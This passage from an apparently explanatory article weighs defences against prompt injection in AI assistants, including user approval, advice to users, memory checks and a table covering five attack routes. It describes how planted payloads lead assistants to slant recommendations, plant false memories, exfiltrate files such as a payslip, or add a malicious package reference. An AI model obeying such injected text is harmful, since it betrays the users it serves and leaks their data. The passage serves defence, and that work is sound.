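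None of these limits prevents a payload from slanting a summary or a recommendation, because the assistant needs no special access to give bad advice and the advice goes only to the user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that even if the assistant can email only the user's co-workers, an attacker could have it ask one of them to approve something or ignore a security alert.

Approval by the user is the last check before an action takes effect. TechRepublic recommends requiring it for payments, data exports, access changes, destructive operations and any use of passwords or keys. An approval request is most useful if it shows the actual recipient and attachment. "Send payslip.pdf to this outside address?" would alert many people who had asked for a summary, while "Carry out the plan?" would not. Reviewing an email is fairly easy on a computer but much harder through a voice assistant.

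Asking users for approval too often makes them less attentive, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. Approval also fails when the harmful part of an action looks like something the user wanted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a coding agent that adds a reference to a malicious software package instead of downloading it. When the program fails to run, the user downloads the missing package.

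### Advice to users

Microsoft and Varonis advise users to read a pre-filled prompt before running it and to be careful with links that open an AI tool. No study seems to have tested whether people can follow this advice, or whether those who receive it avoid more attacks. However, the advice can't stop some of the attacks because of how they work.

Users can't protect themselves by reading the prompt if the assistant sends it immediately, the message box hides the payload or the prompt is unreadable. Microsoft suggests hovering over a link to see where it leads, which can reveal the prompt in the address. But a long prompt full of codes such as `%20` is hard to read, and phones have no pointer.

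To avoid untrusted links, users also have to know which ones to distrust. The links in Reprompt and SearchLeak led to Microsoft's genuine websites, and all the companies in Microsoft's study of planted memories were real businesses. Microsoft advises people to treat AI links as cautiously as programs they download. Someone who followed this advice would rarely click a "Summarize with AI" button, which is safe but also means missing out on harmless ones.

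Microsoft suggests that users check the assistant's saved memories after a suspicious click and delete any they don't recognise. This can work if a memory names an unfamiliar company, but one that describes a plausible preference is easy to overlook. In the same article, Microsoft warns that users who suspect a problem wouldn't know how to check or fix it. It also suggests asking the assistant to explain a doubtful recommendation and provide references. The references may help, but the explanation is weak evidence of what caused the recommendation.

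Varonis tells users to close the session and report it if an assistant behaves strangely, but in its own test, closing the Copilot tab didn't stop the theft. A report could still help the provider protect other people.

The most practical precautions don't require users to recognise an attack. Instead of clicking a summary button, a user can open the assistant and type the request, which keeps the button's prompt out of the chat. The person with the remote-work article can paste it into a chat with memory and connected services switched off, and email the summary to the team themselves. This takes a minute longer, and the summary might still be slanted, but the assistant couldn't reach the payslip.

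The table shows whether each defence works against each of the five routes. "Partly" means that a defence stops only some attacks, or works only if the model or the user responds correctly.

| Defence | Copied text | Pre-filled links | Saved memories | Uploads | Things handed to an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing hidden characters | Hidden payloads only | Hidden payloads only | Hidden payloads only | Invisible characters, but not white text | Hidden payloads only |
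| Labelling text by source | Partly, but not for prompts the user wants to run | Partly | Partly, if the note keeps its label | Partly | Partly for pages, but not for false offers or skills |
| Confirming a pre-filled prompt | No | Stops automatic sending; otherwise partly | Partly, for memories planted through links | No | No |
| Asking before saving a memory | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Filters and keyword searches | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly for injections, but rarely for false offers |
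| Fixing a plan before reading outside text | No | No | Only if the application treats memories as outside text | Protects the choice of actions if the file counts as outside text | Protects the choice of actions on pages, but not against false offers or skills |
| Least privilege | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss, but not biased advice | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |
| Limits on where data may go | Limits theft of data | Limits theft of data | Limits theft of data, but not biased advice | Limits theft of data | Limits theft of data, but not payments |
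| Approval of consequential actions | Partly | Partly | Partly, but not for biased advice | Partly | Partly |
| Advice to read and check | Partly, if the payload is visible | Partly, if the assistant waits | Partly, if the note looks odd | Rarely | Rarely |
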